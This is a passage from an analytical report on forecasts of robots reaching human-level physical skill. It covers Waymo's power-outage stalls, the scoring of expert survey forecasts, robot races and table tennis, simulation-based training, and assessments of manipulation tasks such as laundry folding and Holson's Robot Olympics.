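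On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars needing human help at once. At its peak, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the jams.

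The power cut also took down mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis getting stuck after an earthquake or fire. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

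A company that staffs its control room for an average day can be overwhelmed when a single cause makes its whole fleet need help at once. The same could happen with household robots after a bad software update, or on the first evening of a heatwave when every window handle sticks. The average number of interventions per hour would not reveal this risk. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the need for staff, but it is an improvement only if the cars make good enough decisions without help.

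### What researchers expected in 2016

Executives' promises are a poor sample of informed opinion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a better one, a mid-2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Three of the survey's 32 narrow tasks were physical, and 28 to 35 people answered for each of those three.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible after 10, 20 and 50 years. The second group's answers tended to imply later dates, so Grace and colleagues combined both sets of answers.

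| Task | Even chance, both wordings combined | 90% chance, median of those asked for years | State of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Mid-2026 | Not met by 2023, and apparently still not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | Late 2024 | Mid-2031 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | Early 2028 | Mid-2036 | Not yet due |
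| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Mid-2036 | Limited driverless freight runs in Texas since 2025 |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Mid-2036 | Not yet due |

The laundry forecast was clearly wrong. Figure's robots still failed 44% of their household trials in September 2026, and those trials involved towels, which are easier to fold than shirts. The race forecast could still come true. If robots can already sprint faster than people, as the reports from Beijing claimed, it seems quite possible that they will outrun people over five kilometres by early 2028.

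Levermore (2023) scored the whole list as of February 2023 with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met, and ten were. Moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse. Levermore concluded that text and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

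The verdict on robotics rested on very little evidence. The researchers had given only one physical task, laundry, an even chance by then. They had given the other two about 10% each, which was about right, and their forecasts for the three physical tasks alone score a respectable 0.09. The ten-year forecasts will be more informative. They fall due by mid-2027, allowing the extra year in the definition of "feasible". If robots still can't meet the laundry and LEGO standards by then, the score for the physical tasks will be 0.44, much worse than answering 50% to everything. If a robot meets the laundry standard but not the LEGO one, the score will be 0.17. Even that result will deserve little weight, because with only three tasks, laundry alone can decide whether the forecasts look poor or rather good.

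Forecasts for the laundry task were later in a 2019 survey, which also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 16 people gave a median 55% chance of the task being achieved within ten years, by 2029, whereas the earlier forecast had been an even chance by early 2022. For the LEGO task, 22 people gave a median 58% chance within ten years. Part of the shift in the laundry forecast probably comes from the wording, since the 2019 survey figures are based on a question that tends to produce later dates.

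### A sceptic's dates

Most of the 2018 predictions that Brooks scores each year take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032, no generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030, and no robot that helps old people with several physical tasks before 2028. He also expected no regular use before 2028 of robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door.

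He admits to slight optimism, and battery-electric cars are one example. He thought they could reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, but they made up less than 8.5% in 2025. In mid-2026 he declared seven predictions correct before their dates had arrived. These included the ones on elder care and parcels, because he had seen no reliable demonstration of either. He had thought a laboratory robot could get around an ordinary cluttered American home as early as 2026, but he knows of none that can.

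Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are forgiving, because they fail only if the event happens before the date and count as correct if it never happens. Even so, the most important one for judging physical skill arguably failed. Brooks concedes that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looks and feels like the one he predicted for 2032 at the earliest, eight years before that date. He doesn't count the prediction as wrong, because people help the cars and Waymo often won't drop him at his door.

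Those shortcomings are real, but passengers do cross the city with no one in the driver's seat, so it is fair to count the forecast as at least half wrong.

His prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 will probably hold, though by a smaller margin than he expected. When he declared it correct ahead of time, he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought a fivefold increase in 2027 was out of the question. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, so it would now need to grow about three and a half times by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

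### Four time scales

Brooks thinks bad forecasts come from mixing up processes that run at different speeds, and in August 2026 he set out four time scales. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, sometimes far longer. Hype can build within months. Well-engineered software takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of use at scale.

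In 1985 Brooks and, independently, two researchers in Toulouse worked out how a robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks says the idea took thirty years to start becoming practical.

Driving roughly fits Brooks's scheme. The hype of 2016 and 2017 far exceeded what the cars could do, and the 4,000 licensed Waymos in San Francisco are a small share of the city's cars. But Brooks's research stage ends with a solid demonstration and his deployment stage begins with a solid product, and he gives no figure for the time between them. For driving, that period lasted 33 years if the demonstration was the one in Munich in 1987, or 13 if it was the Urban Challenge in 2007. Household robots are probably in that period now, so the scheme includes no estimate for the stage that matters most to a forecast for 2033.

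A company could reach general parity with a single system, before it has built a thousand of them, but parity in paid work requires some deployment first, and deployment is slow. Both kinds of parity could still arrive early even if the economy takes fifty years to change.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. In 2010, Google announced that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles with people on board to supervise.

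In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he expected them to take years, and that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. This is the best recent evidence that an informed person can be too pessimistic about manipulation, but it doesn't show that the robot could do the same tasks every day. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot can appear to have mastered a task in a demonstration and still perform it unreliably in use.

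People probably remember failed optimism more than failed pessimism. Simon's sentence still circulates because it was bold and very wrong, while a sceptic who says "not for a long time" gives no date to check. Brooks's chart has the same bias, since it collects what executives promised at the height of the excitement. The 2016 survey avoids this bias because Grace and colleagues fixed the list in advance, and the researchers were about right overall on that list. Selective memory still can't explain the laundry forecast, because it was on the list from the start.

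Even with a fixed list of milestones, people can disagree about which have been met. *Atari early*, a post about the same survey, treats an Atari game-playing milestone as reached before its median forecast date of 2026, but Levermore marks professional-level play on all Atari games as unmet.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new forecast is to come true. A simple way to turn a class into a probability is Laplace's rule. If $s$ of $n$ past forecasts came true, the chance for the next one is

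$$p = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The added numbers stop a short run of failures from implying that success is impossible.

| Past cases | Came true | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' self-driving dates up to 2025, as scored by Brooks | 0 of 18 | 5% |
| General-purpose or household robots (Simon's date, Moravec's 2010 and 2020, South Korea's 2013) | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Milestones of all kinds with at least an even chance by early 2022, as scored by Levermore | 4 of 8 | 50% |
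| Holson's challenges, completed within months | 11 of 15 | 71% |

The starting estimate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 71%. The lowest figure is too low because the 18 promises were hardly independent. The executives were watching the same demonstrations and each other, and their forecasts failed for much the same reasons. Counting them as two failures instead of 18 gives 25%. Holson's challenges are relevant to parity on selected skills but not to general parity, since a company could see the list and work on it. The second row is the closest match for general parity, although it has only four cases.

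Counting only the forecasts that came true on time also treats one that came true three years late like one that never came true. Brin promised self-driving cars for ordinary people in five years. They took eight years in Phoenix and twelve in San Francisco, or 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as he promised. If someone in 2026 promises a general household robot by 2030 and it takes longer by the same factors, it would arrive between 2032 and 2036. That range includes the end of 2033, so the record of self-driving forecasts is weaker evidence against the early 2030s than the number of missed deadlines suggests.

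A threshold of 90% success also supports the optimists' case. A car that fails on one journey in ten is useless, and Waymo spent much of its long development removing rare, dangerous failures. A robot that fails to fold one shirt in ten does little harm. But driving is simpler in important ways. Brooks points out that a car has three controls (steering, engine and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints. A robot's hand also has to touch objects to do its work, which a car avoids.

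The main objection to relying on this record is that today's robots learn their policies from data, whereas engineers wrote most of the old ones by hand. This is a good reason to give little weight to Simon's forecast and those about early household robots, but a much weaker reason to ignore the driving forecasts and the 2016 survey. Neural networks had overtaken older methods in computer vision by 2012, before car makers made most of their promises. The survey's respondents were machine-learning researchers who knew about learned policies, and its LEGO question cited a robot that had learned to join large pieces. They still expected robots to fold laundry by early 2022, which proved too early.

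The older forecasts predate robot foundation models, and very few forecasts about robots that use these models have come due. Holson's predicted slower progress than occurred, and Rintamaki's will almost certainly prove too fast. With so little to go on, the older record should still count, but for less, and about one in five is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of general parity by the end of 2033. Evidence about what robots can do now should be able to change that estimate a lot.

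## Where do robots already move as well as people?

The best evidence that robots can match people physically comes from sport. Robots have run faster than any human, and they have beaten champion drone pilots and professional table tennis players, though not every time.

### Running

Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025, and only six of the 21 entrants finished. Smithsonian magazine (2026) describes robots that kept falling, lost their heads or spun out of control. In 2026 Lightning, a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran the 21 km in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57:20. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that the robot navigated the course on its own.

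People steered about 60% of the robots in the Beijing half-marathon by remote control, according to Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026). One of these, made by Honor, crossed the line first in 48:19. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which raised 48:19 to about 58 minutes and gave the title to an Honor robot that steered itself. The two robots were of the same type and finished about two minutes apart, so autonomy seems to have slowed the winner only slightly on this course.

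Lightning averaged about 25 km/h. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, which no person has done. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave robots an even chance of outrunning people over this distance on city streets by early 2028. If a marked race course counts as city streets, robots reached this milestone nearly two years before that date.

Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from a Beijing robotics centre, won the 100 m final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. Bleacher Report's *Robot Tops Usain Bolt Track Record With Historic 100m Time* (2026), also citing AP, gives the robot's time as 8.84 seconds, which would still beat Bolt. AP doesn't mention whether the sprinters steered themselves. Despite its speed, the winner was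 not fully competent at running by human standards, because it could not stop safely. It was among several robots that ran into a padded barrier after the finish. Staff sprayed burning robots with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of the runners off on stretchers.

Some of the improvement also came from better bodies. An Honor engineer told PBS (2026) that Lightning had legs about 95 cm long, modelled on those of top athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Marathon Handbook's *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* (2026) reports that Honor then lengthened the legs to 1.05 m between events. Race times therefore overstate how much the robots' sensing and control improved. Still, most of the 2025 entrants failed to stay upright for 21 km, and long legs don't solve that problem.

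### Drone racing and table tennis

Drone pilots race by steering small aircraft through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Swift, an autonomous drone with a stereo camera, first beat champion-level pilots in 2022. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a later drone from Delft University of Technology that needs only one camera and a motion sensor. In April 2025 it entered an independently organised contest in Abu Dhabi, in a hall 100 metres long. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the fastest human in the knockout rounds. It reached 100 km/h and knocked out three human world champions. However, none of the three recorded a finishing time in the heat they lost to the drone, and the drone didn't record one in the final.

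In the next contest, in January 2026, the pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing by five heats to four, although the drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead and flew clean laps until it crashed. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that recovery was the difference between the two. She added that unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the drone's camera and that another drone nearby can disturb its sensors. In a race between four autonomous drones earlier that day, only one completed the track.

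Racing at 100 km/h seems to depend heavily on knowing the course. The human and AI champions knew where the gates were, but a later contest, the AI Grand Prix, hid the gate positions from the teams. In the semi-final, according to Lupa.cz's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech team's drone searched for one gate at a time and flew through each cautiously. A team from Kazakhstan flew at full speed and hit the frame of the first gate. The Czech team came ninth of 15 and reached the final, so caution was apparently competitive.

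Table tennis is a better test of reactions because the opponent tries to be unpredictable. In its first tests, Sony AI's robot arm Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Between February and April 2026, it played eight current or recently ranked professionals and won at least one match against seven of them. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists wins over Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's rankings, and Miu Hirano, who was once fifth.

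Results against men were more mixed. Ace won all of its matches against one of the four men, half of them against another, one in three against another, and none against the last. Hirano thought it could rank in the women's top ten but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Sony AI's measurements partly support her view. Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce their most extreme spin.

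Five of the nine sessions were internal tests with no outside umpire, and none of the players had faced Ace before. Professionals normally study their opponents, so they might do better with practice against it. Shiomi, the only player who returned for a second session, did slightly worse, but that is only one case. Fortune (2026) reports that Ace uses nine cameras around the court, so it also sees more than any player can. Ace has roughly matched human players at one selected skill, using equipment that a household robot could not carry with it.

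### How a robot learns to race

Robots mostly learn these skills in simulation. MonoRace is a good example because its method is simple and well documented.

Engineers first write a simulation of the drone, a set of equations for how its propellers, motors and air resistance affect its motion. They then choose a reward, a score for each moment of flight. The drone gains points for progress through the gates and loses them for crashing or rotating too fast. A small neural network, called the policy, starts by issuing roughly random motor commands. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports millions of attempts, which would be impractical with real drones.

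No simulator matches reality exactly, so the team varied the physics from one attempt to the next. For most of its networks, nearly every physical parameter could differ from its measured value by 40% or 50%. In general terms, this kind of training looks for the policy settings $\theta$ that give the highest average total reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

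Here $\xi$ is a version of the physics drawn at random from a range $P$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. A policy that scores well across the range has a good chance of working on the real machine, because the real physics is effectively one more version.

The last step is to copy the policy to the real drone. MonoRace's policy has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and commands the motors 500 times a second, while separate software works out the drone's position from the camera. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes fell outside a 30% margin around the model's predictions, but the drone kept flying. Real lap times closely matched simulated ones.

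Simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator left out the vision system's mistakes. The team also had to trade speed for safety, so the policy that beat the champions was not its most reliable one. The most reliable policy succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, with most failures due to hardware or development problems. It took about 23 seconds to finish the course, more than three seconds longer than the best human heat.

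Engineers commonly train legged robots the same way, but simulate joints and ground instead of propellers and air. Ace needed more real-world data. Its simulator has to predict how a spinning ball flies and bounces off the table and the racket, so Sony AI combined physics equations with corrections learned from real shots. The team also kept adding shots from matches against stronger players, because a policy trained only on weaker opponents would not be ready for them.

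### Why the method suits running better than buttoning a shirt

A drone in flight touches only air. A running robot's foot touches the ground for a fraction of a second, and a few numbers, such as friction and stiffness, describe that contact fairly well. If the foot lands slightly wrong, the robot can correct the error on its next step. The reward is also simple, because it increases with every metre the robot moves forward.

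Buttoning a shirt has none of these advantages. The fingers, button and cloth stay in contact, and the cloth bends differently every time. The fingers also hide the buttonhole from the camera when the robot most needs to see it. A simulator has to get many small forces right at once, and its errors build up over the movement. Varying the simulated physics helps less when nobody knows what range of cloth behaviour to cover. A robot that starts with random finger movements may also never get a button through a hole, so it would earn no reward unless engineers rewarded intermediate steps.

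Handling objects also takes more precision than moving around. Rivière and Denain observe that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes Benjie Holson's guess, based on videos, that robots trained on human demonstrations are precise to about 1–3 cm. That is enough to cross a room or fold a towel, but probably not to button a shirt, since a shirt button is about 1 cm wide.

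The three navigation tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026 fit this pattern.

| Task | What robots did | What was missing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a person through a large building | Wheelchairs carried passengers between floors at Narita Airport; other robots carried goods around hospitals | One robot that does it all, including doors and lifts, in new buildings | Pilot |
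| Deliver food at least 500 m away | Wheeled robots delivered in Japan at about 7 km/h; some four-legged robots reach 15 km/h | Service beyond small zones; wheeled robots sometimes got stuck in the road | Pilot |
| Inspect or survey under water | Several vehicles did this commercially; one works down to 300 m | Handling objects, which the task did not require | Commercial use |

Robots are weakest at the part of the building task that needs a hand. The airport wheelchairs connect to the lift electronically, so they don't have to press a button. In research settings, two robots that operated lifts themselves were at least five times slower than a person. Rivière and Denain had no published failure rates for most of these systems, so they inferred high reliability from years of commercial use. The ratings are therefore better evidence that robot navigation is useful than that it matches human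 performance.

### Shows and surprises

In July 2026 two humanoid robots fought in a cage in Shenzhen, and one kept fighting after its head came off. TechCentral cites the fight as a sign of progress in two-legged control. The robots' balance was impressive, but the fight doesn't show that they chose their own moves, because a robot can balance itself while its kicks come from a fixed routine or a person with a controller. If the robot fought as well without its head, the choice of moves probably didn't depend on sensors in the head. The roboticist Angelo Cangelosi warned that demonstration videos rarely show failed attempts.

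A dance or a martial arts display is hard to judge because the engineers know every move in advance. A test is more informative if it introduces a change the robot could not have expected. Ace passes such a test whenever a new opponent serves. Rivière and Denain also describe a control system from the company SkildAI that adapts to jammed motors, missing limbs and unexpected loads. Adapting to these problems is better evidence of general movement skill than a backflip on a flat stage.

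In November 2026, a University of Maryland team won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge, where drones and robot dogs looked for casualties in simulated disasters. The team and its medics found everyone, while medics without robots found about half. But people controlled the team's robots manually for nearly 40% of each run, according to UA.News' *Команда из Мэриленда выиграла $1,5 млн в конкурсе DARPA* (2026).

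### Falls and batteries

A wheeled robot that loses power usually stops where it is, but a two-legged one falls over. The energy of the fall can be much greater than the energy of walking. If the robot's centre of mass drops by a height $h$ while it walks at speed $v$, the ratio is

$$\frac{mgh}{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2} = \frac{2gh}{v^2}$$

When a walking robot falls, a drop of 80 cm releases about 8 times the kinetic energy it had at an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, whatever the robot weighs. An emergency stop, the standard protection on factory robots, can make a humanoid fall and so make it more dangerous to a child beside it. Brooks counts safe walking near people among the problems that makers of two-legged robots have yet to solve. Wheeled robots avoid much of the danger, but they can't climb ordinary stairs.

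Batteries are another constraint. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge, so an eight-hour shift would take four charges or battery swaps. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

Short battery life and the risk of falling would not necessarily keep a robot from meeting the threshold for approaching general parity. The threshold has no endurance requirement, and a robot on wheels could do many of the hundred tasks in homes without stairs. Even Amazon's Proteus, a slow warehouse robot, moves at roughly 4 km/h, more than half an adult's walking pace. Both problems matter more for parity in paid work, because an employer has to pay for charging time, spare batteries and any space needed to keep people clear of a robot that might fall.

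The sports results make it less likely that poor balance or slow reactions will limit robots in 2033, which is a reason to raise the starting estimate of one in five slightly. Raising it further would require evidence about hands. Lightning's success shows how quickly robots can catch up with people when simulation is accurate and the reward is obvious, but none of these contests required a robot to pick up an unfamiliar object and do something useful with it.

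## How well do robots handle objects in tests?

Robots now handle objects fairly well when they have been trained for the particular job, and much worse when they haven't. Rivière and Denain published the broadest check of this for Epoch AI on 10 February 2026. They assessed navigation and eleven tasks that need a hand or a gripper, five from industry and six from the home.

For each task they wrote a definition and looked for the best robot of any shape. They checked how often it succeeded, how fast it was, what it cost and whether it coped with new objects and places. Then they gave the task one of five ratings:

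- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots can do most of the task with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting, so a company could consider using them.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in real use, but in a small area or a limited role.
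- Production deployment: robots do it commercially, at the quality and safety the trade requires.

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | What robots did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varied weight and fragility | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm stowed anything from books to bags of sweets at near-human speed | Works only in an area without people, and hardly moves around |
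| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid worked for an uncut hour with a claimed 95% accuracy | About four times slower than a worker; no new package types |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts | Speed; reliability on harder garments |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Often failed on the first try |
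| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Inserted four types of rigid plug without a failure, at 27 seconds each | Working inside a cramped case |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits | Used a key, put earphones in their case, laced shoes | New locks, cases and shoes |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Poured from a can at half human speed or better | Accuracy (water landed on leaves and the floor); new plants |
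| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded a dishwasher, scrubbed a pan, wiped counters | One robot that does all of it |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried a bag out of a building; dropped one into an outdoor bin | Lifting the bag out of its indoor bin and closing it |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Held planks in position | Tools, screws, following a plan |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Fried meat, made a sandwich | Whole recipes, and learning new ones |

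Four of the eleven tasks were at least validated in the laboratory, but this doesn't mean robots can do about a third of everyday tasks. Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because enough demonstrations existed to judge them, so their list leaves out chores that nobody has tried to demonstrate. Each rating also describes whichever robot is best at that task, and that robot may not be able to do the others. Vulcan, for example, isn't built to make beds. A robot can also meet the definition for laundry while taking ten times as long as a person, but the threshold for approaching general parity allows only twice as long.

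### Laundry, keys and a dressing table

Rivière and Denain define basic laundry as T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters, excluding anything that needs unbuttoning first. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots took about five times as long as a person on a towel, at least ten times as long on jeans and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt. Its π0.6 model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

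DYNA Robotics chose easier items and got much better reliability. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. The robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person needs about a minute, so either the fold was elaborate or the person worked slowly.

Robots are worse at inserting small objects. Under the definition, a robot must insert a key, card or straw that differs from those in its training data, and none of the tests met that condition. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person would to unlock a lockbox and a door. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on those locks. A Google DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person to lace shoes.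 It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after training on 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version after training on 3,000. ByteDance's robot got laces through eyelets 83% of the time.

A robot that opens one door with one key has little practical use, because a fixed machine built for that lock would do the job better. The skill becomes valuable when the robot can apply it to other keys.

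Rivière and Denain's furniture task was for a robot with no training on the particular model to build something like IKEA's Nordkisa dressing table soundly, taking at most four times as long as an average person. In the closest attempt, at the University of California, Berkeley, a robot picked up planks and held them in place while a person drove in the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to help the robot grip it.

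### Results since February

The rating for laundry now looks out of date. Physical Intelligence reported on 24 February that Weave Robotics, which folds customers' clothes, had halved the number of interventions by adding its own data to the training of π0.6. The best later evidence comes from Sunday, an American company whose home robot, Memo, went into 20 unfamiliar homes in the autumn of 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions over several weeks, with no extra training for each home and no hardware failures. This fits the definition of a pilot.

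Sunday also reported that Memo worked without teleoperation for 99.8% of the task time, and that human help lasted under three minutes on average. If help typically took nearly three minutes, operators stepped in about once every 25 hours of folding, or about once every eight hours if it took one minute. Either would be impressive, but the 99.8% measures only how rarely a person took over, so a robot that folded clothes badly without help could score just as high.

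Robots may be further along with folding towels than with folding clothes. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, relayed a claim from the company Gobano on 3 December that its robot folded towels for an 18-hour shift with 99.5% success, at 68% of a worker's rate. If the claim is right, the robot meets the threshold's half-speed requirement, which Physical Intelligence's folding robots were far too slow to meet.

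Robots have become better at tidying bedrooms, but not clearly by enough to earn a higher rating. Figure showed a humanoid tidying a living room in March 2026. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, from the same year, two humanoids made a bed, hung up clothes and tidied the rest of the room in under two minutes. Earlier demonstrations by other companies were so slow that the companies often sped up the video as much as tenfold. But in September, Figure's success rate on chores that included bed-making was the 56% already mentioned. Figure ran that test in real homes, so it is better evidence than a demonstration on a set, though it was still a trial and not a service.

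The assessment of cooking should probably stay unchanged. On 16 April, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a model that peeled vegetables and, with coaching, cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer. Rivière and Denain's definition requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reported on 1 October that the makers of another robot, Taku, say it chops vegetables, loads washing machines, folds towels and stocks shelves. If one machine can do all of that reliably, it would be better evidence for general parity than another improvement in towel folding.

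### The Robot Olympics

Holson wrote *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* because he was disappointed by robot sports. It sets fifteen everyday tasks in five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertips and wet work), with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each. Holson started from what robots could already do after people guided them through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times and trained a neural network to imitate the recordings. Robots trained this way had little sense of force or touch and could do little with their fingers except open and close them. Because such robots are suited to handling towels, Holson looked for tasks that would be harder for them.

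For example, a robot has to hold a self-closing door open while it walks through. Spreading peanut butter takes a firm grip on the knife and a light touch on the bread. To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, real-time video of one successful attempt, with the robot working on its own and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson did.

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025 for getting through a round-knob door in 18 seconds. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented robots that turned a sock inside out, used a dog-waste bag, washed a greasy pan and did several other tasks. For each task, the company gave its latest model, based on π0.6, additional training, usually with less than nine hours of new data. It gave the same training to an ordinary model of images and text that had not previously been trained on robot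 data. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, so experience with other robot tasks evidently mattered a great deal.

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. Physical Intelligence reported this openly and said it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate. News reports said the robots "completed 11 of the 15 challenges", which sounds much better than a 52% success rate.

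The 11 also seems to include an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. Holson's rules forbid tools for that task, and Physical Intelligence didn't count it, which leaves ten. The robot could not hang up the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It also picked its key up from a table, but Holson had asked for someone to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's hand, and he still lists that version as unclaimed. The result is still impressive, but with ten successes instead of 11, Laplace's rule gives 65% for this reference class instead of 71%.

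Holson responded to these results with *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a second set of challenges that includes catching an egg, hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover and sorting a hand of cards without showing them to an opponent. Some readers had complained that the robots only waved the sponge around in the cleaning tasks, so one new challenge is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. He also dropped the requirement that videos run at real speed, because he couldn't get robot companies to stop speeding them up.

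### How a demonstration flatters a robot

A single video is weak evidence because a company can film until the robot gets it right. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of producing a good clip within three attempts. Even one that succeeds 10% of the time will probably produce one within seven. Filming an uncut hour, as Figure did with the packages, removes most of the advantage of choosing which attempt to show.

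SkildAI's robot put earphones into their charging case and corrected them when they were misaligned, though magnets in the case probably helped. Rivière and Denain estimated that the robot was at least three times slower than a person, but they couldn't be more precise because the company changed the video's playback speed so often.

Resets also make a robot look more capable than it is. Between attempts, somebody usually puts the towel back in its heap or the key back on the table, and has some choice about where. A robot in a home has to continue from the results of its last mistake, such as a shirt on the floor behind it. The practical events at the Humanoid Robot Games were revealing for this reason. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, says a robot must notice and fix problems by itself, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifts.

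Resets also make rigorous testing slow. Ten attempts per task is not a strict standard, because a robot with a true success rate of 74% will succeed on all ten about once in every twenty tests. Even so, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would require a thousand resets, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. This probably helps explain why outside tests are rare.

Researchers at the GRASP Lab in Pennsylvania got early access to Physical Intelligence's π0 and describe more than 300 trials in *Pi0 Experiment in the Wild*. They found it hard to benchmark every task rigorously, so they asked the robot to do whatever interested them. This method is less orderly than using a fixed list of tasks, but it is difficult for a developer to train for. The researchers called π0 promising and also recorded its common failures.

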